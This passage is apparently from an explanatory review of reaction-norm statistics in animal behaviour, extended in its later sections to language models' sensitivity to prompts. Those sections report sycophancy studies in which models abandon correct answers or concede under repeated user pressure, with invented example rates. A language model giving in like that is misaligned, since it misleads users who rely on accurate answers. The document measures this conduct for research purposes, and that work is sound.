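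Researchers also disagreed about repeatability. In the survey, 69 percent said it measures how consistent or predictable individuals are. But repeatability can also rise when animals become more different from each other without becoming any steadier. It rises from 0.4 to 0.5 if the variance among individuals grows from 1 to 1.5 while the variance within them stays at 1.5. It rises by the same amount if the variance within individuals falls from 1.5 to 1 while the variance among them stays at 1.

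A reader needs both variances to tell these cases apart. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues also reviewed 88 articles that estimated repeatability, and only 27 reported both.

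## When does an estimated slope mislead?

Variance within individuals can also distort estimates of their slopes. If each fish's behavior varies more from trial to trial as the predator smell gets stronger, the scores spread out. Scores also spread out when the lines for different fish fan out, and researchers using a random regression can mistake one pattern for the other. Small samples, a poorly chosen environmental variable and the scale of measurement can mislead researchers too. Some of these errors create false differences in slope, and others hide real ones.

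### Scatter that changes with the environment

Suppose every fish has the same slope and the intercept variance is 1. The residual variance is 1 in the weakest smell (x = −2) and 3 in the strongest (x = 2). A researcher who tests each fish once in each smell will find a variance of 2 in the weakest smell and 4 in the strongest, and a covariance of 1 between a fish's two scores.

If she fits a random regression with a single residual variance, the estimates σa² = 1.8, σb² = 0.2, σab = 0.25 and σe² = 0.4 reproduce all three numbers exactly. Other combinations would also work, but all of them have a slope variance of at least 0.05, so she will find differences in slope that don't exist.

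Testing each fish twice in the strongest smell would expose the error. The two scores would have a covariance of 1, because the lines are parallel, but the estimates above predict 3.6. Even with those extra scores, an equation with one residual variance couldn't describe the fish correctly, so its estimates would be a compromise.

Ramakers and colleagues simulated this problem with data sets that covered 20 or 40 years with different conditions. Each data set had 500 individuals, each observed two or five times. The intercept variance was 3, and the residual variance averaged 10. The correlation between residual variance and the environment ranged from almost zero to 0.8. The slope variance was 0.003, 0.3 or 1, and 0.003 is close enough to zero that a significant result counts as a false positive. They generated 1,000 data sets for each combination of these settings and analyzed each data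 set twice, once with a single residual variance and once with a separate residual variance for each group of similar years.

When animals' slopes hardly differed, models with a single residual variance produced more false positives as scatter depended more strongly on the environment. Even with five observations per animal, the false-positive rate could be well above 20 percent, although the test's nominal rate was 5 percent. Using separate residual variances for groups of years with similar conditions kept the rate well below 10 percent. Grouping consecutive years regardless of their conditions didn't help. An earlier study of great tits had grouped years by decade in the belief that, because springs were getting warmer, this would capture the changes in scatter, but later work showed that it didn't.

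Fitting too many residual variances can cause the opposite error, which is missing real differences in slope between animals. With a slope variance of 1 and only two observations per animal, splitting 20 years into four groups, each with its own residual variance, usually reduced the chance of detecting these differences to below 80 percent when the environment varied moderately. This problem disappeared with five observations per animal.

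The same team then reanalyzed laying dates from two Dutch great tit populations, using 4,890 broods from the Hoge Veluwe and 5,250 from the island of Vlieland. The table's last column shows how much worse each equation scored than the best one for that population, on a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity.

| Population | Residual variances | Slope variance | 95% range | Score behind the best |
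|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoge Veluwe | 1 | 0.168 | 0.018 to 0.336 | 117.1 |
| Hoge Veluwe | 4 | 0.039 | 0.000 to 0.135 | 85.5 |
| Hoge Veluwe | 9 | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.123 | 0 |
| Vlieland | 1 | 1.893 | 1.428 to 2.322 | 0 |
| Vlieland | 5 | 1.511 | 1.032 to 2.068 | 39.4 |
| Vlieland | 9 | 0.963 | 0.428 to 1.545 | 19.8 |

On the Hoge Veluwe, laying dates were more scattered in warmer springs. With only one residual variance, differing slopes beat parallel lines by about 42 points, so a researcher would have concluded that females differ in how they respond to spring temperature. With nine residual variances, parallel lines scored almost as well as differing slopes, and the team preferred them as the simpler description. On Vlieland, the slopes differed in every version, but the estimated variance in slopes was about half as large with nine residual variances as with one.

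Many published slopes may have this problem. According to Ramakers and colleagues, only 5 of 26 surveyed studies of individual differences in slope allowed the residual variance to change. Nicolaus, Brommer and colleagues (2013) did the survey in their great tit paper, *Exploring patterns of variation in clutch size-density reaction norms*. The risk is real for behavior, since hermit crabs and female pill bugs, for example, both seem to become less predictable in the heat.

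Estimated variance in slopes can disappear when a model lets residual variance differ between years. *Sand lizard (Lacerta agilis) phenology in a warming world* (Ljungström, Wapstra and Olsson, 2015) analyzed 566 laying dates from 354 Swedish females over 15 years. The slope variance was 10.4 (P < 0.0001) when the model used one residual variance for all years, but zero when each year had its own. The second model fitted much better, and its residual variances ranged from about 9 in one year to 67 in another.

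The lizards may still differ in how they respond. Only 131 females had more than one record, and 77 of those had just two, so Ljungström and colleagues say they may have had too little data to detect real differences. Ramakers and colleagues suspect that fifteen residual variances were too many and that the best equation may fall between the two.

They recommend first plotting the raw variance against the environment, then comparing equations with different numbers of residual variances and reporting which one was chosen. If the software allows it, the residual variance can instead change smoothly with the environment, as in a double hierarchical model, which needs fewer parameters than a separate variance for each group.

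### Too little data

A researcher who finds no differences in slope may have too few observations. There are two well-known sets of recommendations for how many to collect, and they conflict. One comes from *Measuring individual differences in reaction norms* (2011), in which Martin, Nussey and colleagues used simulations to find how much data it takes to detect slope differences. They recommend more than 200 observations in total, with about half as many individuals as observations per individual. Ten fish with twenty trials each would fit that ratio.

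Van de Pol (2012) simulated 5,000 data sets for each of many study designs and recommended at least 40 individuals and 1,000 observations in total, with at least as many individuals as observations per individual. A study of 100 fish with ten trials each would meet this standard.

The two disagree because they have different aims. Twenty trials determine a fish's slope quite well, so ten such fish may be enough to show that slopes differ, but they are too few to estimate reliably how much slopes vary in the population. Even if the researcher knew all ten slopes exactly, the standard error of the estimated variance would be 47 percent of the true value, compared with 14 percent for 100 fish. In van de Pol's simulations, designs with ten or fewer individuals also underestimated the variances of both intercepts and slopes.

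The correlation between intercept and slope needs the most data. Most of van de Pol's 1,000 observations are needed to give the estimated correlation a 50 percent chance of falling within 0.1 of the true value. In data sets of 200 observations or fewer, the estimates were also too high on average. This is another reason to be cautious about whether bold animals respond less, because the stickleback correlation came from only 242 trials and each of the two pill bug correlations came from 300.

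The trial schedule also matters. As an earlier section showed, two trials per animal are useless for this purpose if every animal meets the same two environments. Van de Pol found that three or four shared occasions can still bias the estimates unless there are many animals, but five or more are usually enough.

In wild animals, lifespan limits the number of observations. If researchers follow a population for ten years and record each animal once a year, they get an average of 5.3 records per animal for a species in which 90 percent of adults survive each year, and 1.8 for one in which 50 percent do. Van de Pol's minimum for the short-lived species is therefore 1,500 records instead of 1,000. Researchers often exclude animals with only one or two records, but both sets of simulations support keeping them. Animals with a single record can't show a slope, but they help estimate the other parts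 of the equation.

Van de Pol also reviewed 38 published analyses. The 23 that found differences in slope had a median of 649 observations, and the 15 that found none had a median of 250, so some of those 15 probably missed differences because their samples were too small. Of the 25 behavioral studies, 23 had fewer than 1,000 observations, compared with 4 of the 13 studies of life history and body form.

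These minimums are optimistic, because the simulations assumed straight-line reaction norms, normally distributed scores and constant residual variance. Counts and yes-or-no outcomes contain less information per trial, so they need more trials. Both papers come with free software for simulating a planned study, which is safer than relying on a general rule.

### Estimated slopes as data

After fitting a random regression, a researcher may want to know whether steep slopes go with something else, such as high intercepts or fast growth. Exporting each animal's predicted slope and running an ordinary correlation can mislead, because it treats each prediction as an exact measurement.

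Suppose some fish have trials only at the average smell strength, x = 0. Their scores contain no information about their slopes, so the random regression predicts each slope from the fish's intercept, using the covariance between the two in the whole population. With the earlier invented values (σa² = 1, σb² = 0.3 and σab = 0.2), each of these fish's predicted slope deviation is 0.2 times its predicted intercept deviation. The predicted slopes and intercepts of these fish are therefore perfectly correlated, although the true correlation is 0.37. Fish with a few trials at other strengths have the same problem to a lesser degree.

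Houslay and Wilson (2017), in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*, show how much the choice of method can matter with a worked example on two personality traits. BLUP, or best linear unbiased prediction, is the standard way of predicting each animal's deviations. Correlating these predictions gave a highly significant result (P = 0.0019), but estimating the correlation directly from all the raw data gave P = 0.12 and an uncertainty range that included zero.

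They list more than 30 behavioral studies that used predictions this way, all published after a 2010 paper had explained the problem. They don't claim that those studies' conclusions are wrong, and many may be correct. But the published P values are too low, so the field will have more false positives than those values imply.

The remedy is to estimate both traits and their correlation in a single statistical model, as the Ural owl study did for slopes and lifetime number of fledglings, a trait with only one value per female. These models need a lot of data and sometimes fail to produce a sensible answer. According to Houslay and Wilson, such a failure usually means the question can't be answered with the available data, and it doesn't justify going back to the two-step method. Predictions are still useful for decisions about individuals, such as choosing the boldest fish for another experiment.

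### The wrong environmental variable

Field researchers rarely know exactly what their animals respond to. If fish respond to predator smell but the researcher records how cloudy the water is, the estimated slopes will be too shallow. If both variables are standardized and their correlation is r, the estimated average slope is r times its true value, and the estimated slope variance is r² times its true value. With a correlation of 0.5, a true slope variance of 0.3 is estimated as 0.075. The rest of the response is counted as residual variance.

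The choice of variable can therefore determine whether a study finds individual differences. In *Probing variation in reaction norms in wild populations*, Ramakers, Reed and colleagues (2023) cite the collared flycatchers mentioned earlier, which differed significantly in their responses to two of three weather variables. Studies of great tits near Oxford also reached different conclusions depending on how they summarized spring temperature.

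A possible remedy, borrowed from plant breeding, is to use the average behavior of the whole population in each year as x, the measure of the environment. Whatever made most birds lay early that year, known or unknown, then counts as part of the environment.

Ramakers, Reed and colleagues compared two measures of the environment using 2,593 laying dates from 245 guillemots on a Scottish island. An earlier study had related laying dates to an index of North Atlantic weather, found no clear differences in slope between birds, and suggested that colonial birds benefit from breeding at the same time. In the reanalysis, the slope variance was 0.043 (standard error 0.271) with the weather index and 0.338 (standard error 0.227) with the population's average laying date for each year. With the yearly average, a likelihood test clearly favored differing slopes. The weather index explained only 24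 percent of the variation in yearly averages, which makes the earlier study's result unsurprising. The differences in slope were modest, however, so the idea that guillemots benefit from laying together may be partly right.

This method shows that individuals differ in how closely they follow the population, but not what they are responding to. It also requires a good sample in each environment, preferably at least 50 animals. It works poorly if individuals respond in opposite directions and the average hardly changes, as seems to have happened with the zebrafish in cloudy water. In simulations where a second variable drove most of the average response, the method recovered less of the variation in individual responses to the first variable.

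An omitted variable can also create false differences between slopes. If birds respond more strongly to temperature as they get older, and some birds are measured mostly when young and others mostly when old, their slopes will seem to differ even if every bird changes with age in the same way.

### Lines through curves

Fitting a straight line can cause a similar error if the true reaction norm is curved. Suppose all the fish follow one curve, spending 8 minutes in the open with no predator smell, 6 minutes at strength 2 and none at strength 4. A fish tested at strengths 0 and 2 would have an estimated slope of −1, while a fish tested at 2 and 4 would have an estimated slope of −3. The researcher would conclude that the second fish is three times as responsive, although the two would behave identically at the same smell strength.

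The simplest remedy is to test every fish over the same range. That is often impossible in the field, but researchers can instead add a term for curvature. This requires at least three different conditions, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

A reaction norm can also curve because the response has a minimum or maximum. Suppose the researcher records only whether a fish leaves its shelter. Without predator smell, fish G leaves in 50 percent of trials and fish H in 95 percent. With the smell, G drops to 27 percent and H to 88 percent. Measured in percentage points, the bolder fish, H, seems less responsive, since it drops by 7 and G by 23. Statisticians usually analyze such data on the log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of leaving and the chance of staying. On that scale, both fish drop by about 1, so their lines are nearly parallel.

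Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires and tests. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that interactions can appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale, especially when outcomes are yes-or-no or scores pile up at the top or bottom. Domingue and colleagues (2022) trace false conclusions about interactions to statistical models whose assumptions don't match how the outcome was measured. An ordinary random regression on fish G and H would have this mismatch.

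### Differences that depend on the scale

Even without a limit, the scale can determine whether individuals differ in slope. If fish that start at different activity levels all triple their activity, their lines diverge in raw counts but are parallel on a logarithmic scale. Conversely, *Genetics of Growth Reaction Norms in Farmed Rainbow Trout* points out that parallel lines for body weight become different sensitivities when researchers express the change as a percentage. If better conditions add 100 grams to two trout that would otherwise weigh 200 and 500 grams, the first gains 50 percent and the second 20 percent.

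According to the genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, if lines are parallel on one scale, any curved rescaling makes them non-parallel, and a large enough study will detect the difference. A significant difference in slope may therefore reflect little more than the researcher's choice of scale.

Some differences remain under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. For example, the lines of fish B and C cross, and taking logarithms or square roots changes the distances between scores but not which fish scores higher, so no such rescaling can make the lines parallel. The same is true if one fish spends more time in the open when conditions change and another spends less. When scores vary widely between trials, though, a few extreme ones can obscure even this difference.

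Crossing lines are stronger evidence that individuals really respond differently than a difference in slope alone. If lines are parallel on some scale, individuals keep the same order on every scale, and correlations between environments below 0.4 would be hard to explain. The low correlations that Brommer calculated are therefore more informative than a significant slope variance.

For lines that fan out without crossing, the best scale depends on the question. If the danger to a fish rises with each minute it spends in the open, minutes are the natural unit, and a fish that cuts its time from 10 minutes to 5 has reduced its risk more than one that goes from 2 to 1. If the question is whether the two fish react to the smell in the same way, the logarithmic scale makes more sense, because both fish halved their time. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can often make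 a difference in slope appear or disappear, so it is best to choose the scale beforehand and report whether the result holds on the other one.

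## How could a language model's response to prompts be described as a reaction norm?

A language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt, the text it receives as input. Researchers can test one much as they would test a fish, by giving it the same task under several conditions and scoring the result each time. The parts of the two kinds of study correspond as follows:

| Animal study | Language model study | Example |
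|---|---|---|
| Individual animal | Language model | One released version |
| Environment | Prompt condition | How often the user disputes an answer |
| Behavior | Scored output | Whether the language model abandons a correct answer |
| Repeated trials | Repeated samples | A hundred separate conversations per condition |

The intercept is the expected score under a reference prompt, the slope is the change in that score per unit of the prompt condition, and the residual variance is the scatter among samples that share a prompt. Language models are in some ways easier to study than animals, because a researcher can start every conversation afresh, whereas a fish may get used to the test. A researcher can also put every model through the same conditions, which makes within-individual centering unnecessary.

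It is less clear what counts as the individual. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and companies deploy the same weights with many system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's messages). *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) contrasts humans, whose personality belongs to one continuously acting self, with language models, which are sets of weights used in many roles. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, defines an agent as the weights plus the settings they run with, so a new system prompt makes a new agent. Under that definition, differences in behavior caused by system prompts are differences between individuals. If the individual is the weights alone, the system prompt is part of the environment and those differences are plasticity. Either definition works if the researcher uses it consistently. To compare the weights of ten small language models, Jeong left the system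 prompt at its default for all of them, and the examples below also hold it fixed.

### Three kinds of prompt change

Prompt sensitivity is any change in a language model's output when its prompt changes. The user might reword a question without changing its meaning, put more pressure on the language model, or tell it to behave differently. A reaction norm has a literal slope only when the condition comes in degrees, as pressure does.

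"What is the capital of Peru?" isn't more or less of anything than "Name Peru's capital city." But a researcher can still measure how much language models differ in their reactions to particular wordings. For language model i, wording p and sample k, the score is

zᵢₚₖ = μ + aᵢ + wₚ + dᵢₚ + eᵢₚₖ

Here aᵢ is the language model's lasting deviation from the average, and wₚ is the effect of the wording on all language models. The term dᵢₚ is the extra effect of that wording on that language model. Its variance, the model-by-prompt variance, is the counterpart of I×E for unordered conditions.

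*Machine individuality* (2026) makes this kind of split for single words instead of prompts. Ten language models rated words on 14 scales, five times each. The analysis separated the rating the models shared for each word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's own reaction to particular words (d), and the residual (e). As with slopes, only repeated measurements can separate d from e. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) leaves d out of its equation, and warns that its residual is therefore not pure noise between repeats.

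A researcher could also order the wordings by the average score of all the language models under each one, using that average as x. Ramakers, Reed and colleagues used each year's average laying date in this way. But most studies include too few language models for this to work well.

User pressure can be ranked from weaker to stronger, but the steps may not be equal. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) attributed the same diagnosis to a medical student, a resident, an attending physician or a specialist, ranks with no obvious spacing. In another experiment, they repeated one challenge for ten turns without changing the message, so pressure can be counted in turns. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) instead asked four people to rate how much pressure each statement put on its recipient, and used the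 average rating as x.

Prompts that apply stronger pressure usually also use different words. If a researcher tests only one weak sentence and one strong sentence, an odd reaction to the wording of either will look like a slope, so it is safer to write several sentences for each strength. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution when they compared types of pressure. They kept the sentence that pushed the user's preferred answer the same and changed the words before it, for example from an appeal to authority to an expression of despair. They wrote most of these openings in three versions.

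When a prompt contains an instruction, the response also measures obedience. If a user writes "be cautious" and the answers become more cautious, the language model may just be following the instruction. Jeong therefore tests sensitivity to surroundings by setting a question in a hospital or a boardroom, without telling the language model to act as a doctor.

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three language models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others emphasized one of the three relations. If "contradiction" rises from 30 percent of answers under the neutral prompt to 45 percent under the contradiction prompt, the answers have moved 15 percentage points in the direction of the instruction. This measure distinguishes answers that shift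 toward the instruction from answers that merely change, but it doesn't show whether the model processed the sentences differently or just favored the label that the prompt emphasized.

Most of Basta and colleagues' statements end with a request that the language model change its answer, so some of the concessions may come from following that instruction rather than from pressure. Because the request is the same at every strength of pressure, it should mainly affect the height of the line.

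### Responses to intent and to wording

A useful language model changes its answer when the user wants something different, but not when the user asks for the same thing in other words. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) therefore split the variance of a language model's answers into the share due to the user's intent, the share due to wording and the remainder.

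Suppose a language model estimates driving times. For a trip of 100 miles, its average answer is 110 minutes with one wording and 130 with another. For 200 miles, the averages are 230 and 250. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

The averages for the two distances are 120 and 240 minutes, each 60 minutes from their midpoint, so intent contributes a variance of 60², or 3,600. The averages for the two wordings are each 10 minutes from the average for their distance, so wording contributes 10², or 100. Scatter among repeated answers contributes another 100. Intent therefore accounts for 95 percent of the total variance, and wording and scatter for just under 3 percent each.

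Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as transport and personal finance. Each had 12 versions, which differed in a detail that changed the right answer, such as a person's income. They produced ten wordings of each version by translating it through several languages and back into English, then requested 25 answers to every prompt from each of five language models. Intent accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in answers from the two smallest models and around 50 percent in the three larger ones. The larger models also responded more to wording. People who checked the rewordings found that they largely kept their meaning, but some small changes of meaning may have been counted as wording effects.

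These shares have the same weakness as repeatability, since they depend on the amount of noise. If the standard deviation of repeated driving estimates were 60 minutes instead of 10, the share due to intent would fall from 95 to 49 percent, even though the average answers would be the same. The two smallest language models had the most leftover variance, so their low intent shares may partly reflect noise rather than a weak response.

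Dividing the intent share by the sum of the intent and wording shares removes the noise. In the driving example, this ratio is 97 percent with either amount of scatter. The two smallest language models scored higher on it than the larger ones. Kunievsky and Evans caution against treating these higher scores as better comprehension, because a language model whose answers hardly change with intent may also vary little with wording.

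Measuring the slope in the original units avoids part of this problem. Both versions of the invented language model add 120 minutes for an extra 100 miles, so they are equally responsive to distance, but one is less predictable.

### Three invented language models

Suppose three language models have each answered a question correctly. The user then writes "I think that's wrong" x times, where x can be zero, and asks for a final answer. The researcher runs many conversations for each value of x and records how often each model's final answer is wrong.

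The lines are straight on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). For A the log-odds of abandoning the answer are −3 + 0.2x, for B −3 + 1.2x, and for C −1 + 0.2x. Converting them back gives these rates:

| Challenges (x) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 6% | 14% | 31% |
| 2 | 7% | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 8% | 65% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 86% | 45% |
| Average | 7% | 41% | 36% |

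A and B have the same intercept, so a test without challenges can't tell them apart. After four challenges, A has abandoned the correct answer in 10 percent of conversations and B in 86 percent. A and C have the same slope, and each challenge multiplies their odds of abandoning the answer by about 1.2, compared with 3.3 for B. (In percentage points, C's rate rises more than A's, so their lines are parallel only on the log-odds scale.)

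The reaction norms of B and C cross at x = 2. C abandons correct answers more often than B when there are fewer than two challenges, and less often when there are more. Someone who saw only the averages, 41 and 36 percent, would think B and C behave almost alike.

Real responses may not follow straight lines. If most language models that give in to challenges do so at the first one, the curve will rise quickly and then flatten. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, fitted a separate S-shaped curve to each of 15 language models. They sent each one the same 30 messages, in which a simulated user gradually becomes psychotic, and rated how clearly each reply treated the user as unwell. One language model's ratings changed almost all at once on day 21, so the midpoint of its curve is more informative than an average slope over the 30 days.

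### Choosing the reference prompt

If the researcher sets zero at no challenges, A and B have the same intercept, −3. If she sets it at two challenges, B and C have the same intercept, −0.6. If she sets it at four, B has the highest intercept. So the choice of reference prompt determines which language model looks most easily swayed, just as the reference strength of predator smell determined which fish looked bold.

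For an animal, the researcher can often use the average environment as the reference point. A language model has no single average environment, because a tutoring app and a medical service send it different prompts. The researcher could instead use a conversation without pressure, which could mean either leaving out the turn that challenges the model's answer or replacing it with a neutral one. These two versions may give different results, because an extra turn may change the answer even without disagreement.

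Suppose a language model changes a correct answer in 5 percent of conversations when the user says nothing more, in 15 percent after a neutral request to check it, and in 20 percent after a challenge. Pressure seems to add 15 points when the baseline is saying nothing, but 5 points when it is the neutral request. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) keeps the two baselines separate. In Basta and colleagues' study, language models changed between 0 and 21 percent of their correct answers after a neutral request, so the choice of baseline can greatly affect how large the effect of pressure appears.

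Jeong averages the differences between matched conditions to avoid choosing a baseline. This average measures how strongly a language model responds but not in which direction, so a model that yields to pressure could score the same as one that becomes more resistant.

### Temperature and scatter

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program calculates a probability for every possible token and draws one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so repeated samples from the same prompt are nearly identical.

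Residual variance therefore depends partly on a setting that the researcher chooses. When Kunievsky and Evans lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 0.2, residual variance shrank, especially in the smaller language models. Comparisons of predictability therefore need to use the same temperature throughout. A low temperature can reduce e to almost nothing and still leave d large, so it doesn't make a language model consistent across wordings.

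When a score is yes-or-no, the line already determines how much repeated samples from one prompt vary, so they provide no separate measure of predictability. If the chance of abandoning the answer is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 for language model B with no challenges and 0.23 after two. To estimate predictability separately, a researcher needs a score with more than two values, such as a numerical estimate.

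Temperature can also change the lines. If the final answer is a choice between two single tokens, sampling divides the log-odds by the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns B's line into −6 + 2.4x, so B abandons its answer 0.2 percent of the time without challenges and 97 percent of the time after four. At a temperature of zero, B never abandons its answer after two challenges and always does after three. A and C never abandon theirs within four challenges, so they look identical, although C was far easier to sway at a temperature of 1.

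Averaging over many questions gives a smoother curve because the steps come at different points for different questions. Basta and colleagues ran their experimental conversations at a temperature of zero, so their repeated measurements came from different questions rather than repeated answers to the same question. They calculated uncertainty by resampling the questions.

### Related language models

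Repeated samples from one language model, like repeated trials on one fish, reveal little about the population. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that variation between runs reflects only the randomness in that model's responses.

Adding more language models to a study helps less if the models are related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that many entries on a public leaderboard are altered versions of a few base models, made for example by further training, merging weights or compression. Treating these entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are, just as it would if a biologist tested twenty fish from four broods and treated each fish as independent.

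Suppose a researcher tests 20 language models, five from each of four families, and slopes within a family have a correlation of 0.8. The 20 language models then provide as much information about the average slope as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 4.8, unrelated ones. Basta and colleagues' seven language models include three sizes of Ministral and two variants of GPT-6 Luna, so they aren't seven independent individuals either. One remedy is to include family in the statistical model, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) does by giving each family its own intercept and its own slope for size.

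A researcher who only wants to describe seven particular language models can fit a separate line to each one, as Basta and colleagues did, and collect so many samples that partial pooling would hardly change the estimates. She needs a population only for broader claims, such as that language models with low intercepts tend to have steep slopes. Van de Pol recommends at least 40 individuals, which would be hard to reach with unrelated language models.

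### Where researchers have fitted random slopes

Hardy and colleagues fitted random slopes to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores language models on six benchmarks (standard tests). In their equation, x is the language model's size (the logarithm of its number of weights) rather than its prompt. The intercept and slope can differ by benchmark, architecture, contributor, how the developers prepared the language model for use, and combinations of these.

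To see whether one slope could describe them all, the team calculated

β² / (β² + the sum of the slope variances)

where β is the average slope. A value near 1 means that scores rise with size in much the same way everywhere. The result was 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes was about 94 percent of the average slope. Differences between benchmarks made up 30 percent of the slope variance, contributors 17 percent and architectures 13 percent. The team concludes that an average scaling law for these scores would be misleading. When they estimated a general ability behind the scores instead, a similar index for its slope was 0.97, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

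The slopes of these reaction norms describe groups of language models rather than individual models, because each model has a single size, just as each of Woltereck's water fleas could grow up only once.

*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) comes closer to describing a reaction norm, using a random regression in which each language model has its own slope for prompt length. Five language models attempted 607 mathematics problems five times each. The regression predicted the share of failed attempts from the logarithm of one plus the number of words in the prompt. The average slope was 0.118 and the slope variance was 0.006.

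The square root of this variance is 0.077, about two-thirds of the average slope, although Cabrera and colleagues describe the variance as very small and the lines as nearly parallel. A language model one standard deviation above average would have a slope of about 0.20, nearly five times that of a model one standard deviation below. Five language models are too few to show whether the real differences are that large, and Cabrera and colleagues treat the slopes as descriptive only.

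The intercept variance of 0.281 shows the trouble with an arbitrary zero point. It is the estimated variance among language models for a problem with zero words, where the standard deviation would be 0.53 on a scale of only 0 to 1. At 100 words, the published estimates give a variance of about 0.02.

The longer prompts were also different problems, which may have been harder for other reasons, so the slopes don't show the effect of adding words to a fixed problem. *DEPART* (2026) also fits a slope for each language model, but its x variable is fertility, which reflects how the model's tokenizer splits text in a given language.

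No published study appears to have fitted random slopes for user pressure, or for any other graded change to an otherwise identical prompt. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) fitted a random intercept for each of 19 language models, which captures how readily each model gives in to simulated patients on average but not how its behavior changes with pressure. Yang and colleagues let the effect of pressure differ between eight language models but did not treat the models as a sample from a population. Sterna and colleagues chose not to use mixed-effects models across days, partly because they had only one conversation per language model.

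### Setting the line on purpose

Behavioral ecologists estimate an animal's intercept and slope, but an engineer may be able to choose a machine's. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, proposes doing this for robot swarms. A number τ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly a robot favors, for example, exploring unknown areas. It changes with a cue c, such as battery voltage:

τ(c) = τ₀ + β(c − c̄)

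Here c̄ is the expected value of the cue, τ₀ is the intercept and β is the slope. Suppose the cue is battery charge, c̄ is 50 percent, τ₀ is 0.6 and β is 0.01 per percentage point. The robot's tendency to explore is then 0.9 at 80 percent charge and 0.3 at 20 percent, so it returns to familiar ground before its battery runs out. If β were 0, it would explore just as much at low charge as at high charge.

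Hunt would choose intercepts and slopes for the whole swarm, perhaps making a few robots bold and many cautious. A steep slope isn't always best, because a robot that responds strongly to an unreliable cue will often respond wrongly. In a more advanced version, robots would also revise these values for themselves with experience.

Part of a robot's temperament comes from its motors, sensors and wear, which nobody can change during use. The part in software can be reset at any time. Hunt contrasts this with animals, whose temperament is wholly in the body. If a language model plans the robot's actions, the system prompt could contain the temperament setting. The reaction norm would then be a property of the weights and the system prompt together.

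Hunt's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Writing "boldness = 0.2" into a system prompt wouldn't guarantee the intended behavior, and two language models might respond to the same number differently. An engineer would still have to measure each robot's reaction norm, which, for a robot run by a language model, would partly reflect how well the model follows instructions.

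## What have experiments found about prompts and differences among language models?

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have measured all three parts of a language model's reaction norm, though seldom in the same study. Many report a single figure for "variability" or "sensitivity", which can reflect the model's response to different prompts, the scatter among its repeated answers to the same prompt, or both. Readers can usually tell which by checking what changed between runs.

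### Ratings of 107,083 words

The cleanest separation comes from the word-rating study *Machine individuality*, which Kriegmair and Wulff published in April 2026. Their ten language models were all open, meaning that anyone can download the weights. They rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is or which gender people associate with it. With five repeats at a temperature of 1, this gave 74.9 million ratings. For word i, language model j and repeat k, the rating is

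yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

This is the earlier equation for prompt wordings, with words in place of wordings. Here μ is the overall average, τ is the shared effect of the word, β is the language model's level, ι is the model's own reaction to the word, and ε is the scatter among repeats. The variances of the last four terms add up to the total variance.

Suppose two language models rate how masculine two words are, with these averages over many repeats:

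| | "Truck" | "Poem" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model P | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Language model Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

"Truck" scores 1 above the overall average and P scores 0.5 below it, so P would rate "truck" at 5 if it had no reaction of its own. Its actual rating is 6, so its own reaction is +1. The reactions in the other three cells are also 1 or −1, so the variance of all four is 1. Differences between words add 1 to the total variance, and differences between the models' average levels add 0.25. If repeated ratings have a variance of 0.75, the total is 3, and the model-by-word share is a third.

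In the real data this share averaged 16.9 percent, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for gender association. Agreement about the words accounted for 32.1 percent, and levels and scatter together made up the remaining half or so. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data in which language models had no reactions of their own, the same analysis gave a share below 0.033 percent, so noise can't explain the result. A language model's reactions on 13 of the scales also predicted its reactions on the remaining one better than other language models' reactions did.

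However, this study varied the words it asked language models about but used only one prompt template for each scale. The 16.9 percent therefore measures how differently the models react to those words, and it can't show whether they would also react differently to a reworded request.

### Personality questionnaires

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts they gave to language models. The models rated 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements came one at a time in a single conversation, in 250 random orders, and some runs also used 100 rewordings of each statement. The abstract mentions 25 open language models, but the comparisons of wording and conversation history cover 23.

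The team calculated the standard deviation of each language model's answers to the same question across runs. Even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3. The temperature was zero, so the same prompt should give nearly the same answer every time. But reordering the questions changes the prompt, because different questions and answers then come before a given question. Most of the variation between runs is therefore a response to different prompts. Reordering makes no difference when each question starts a fresh conversation.

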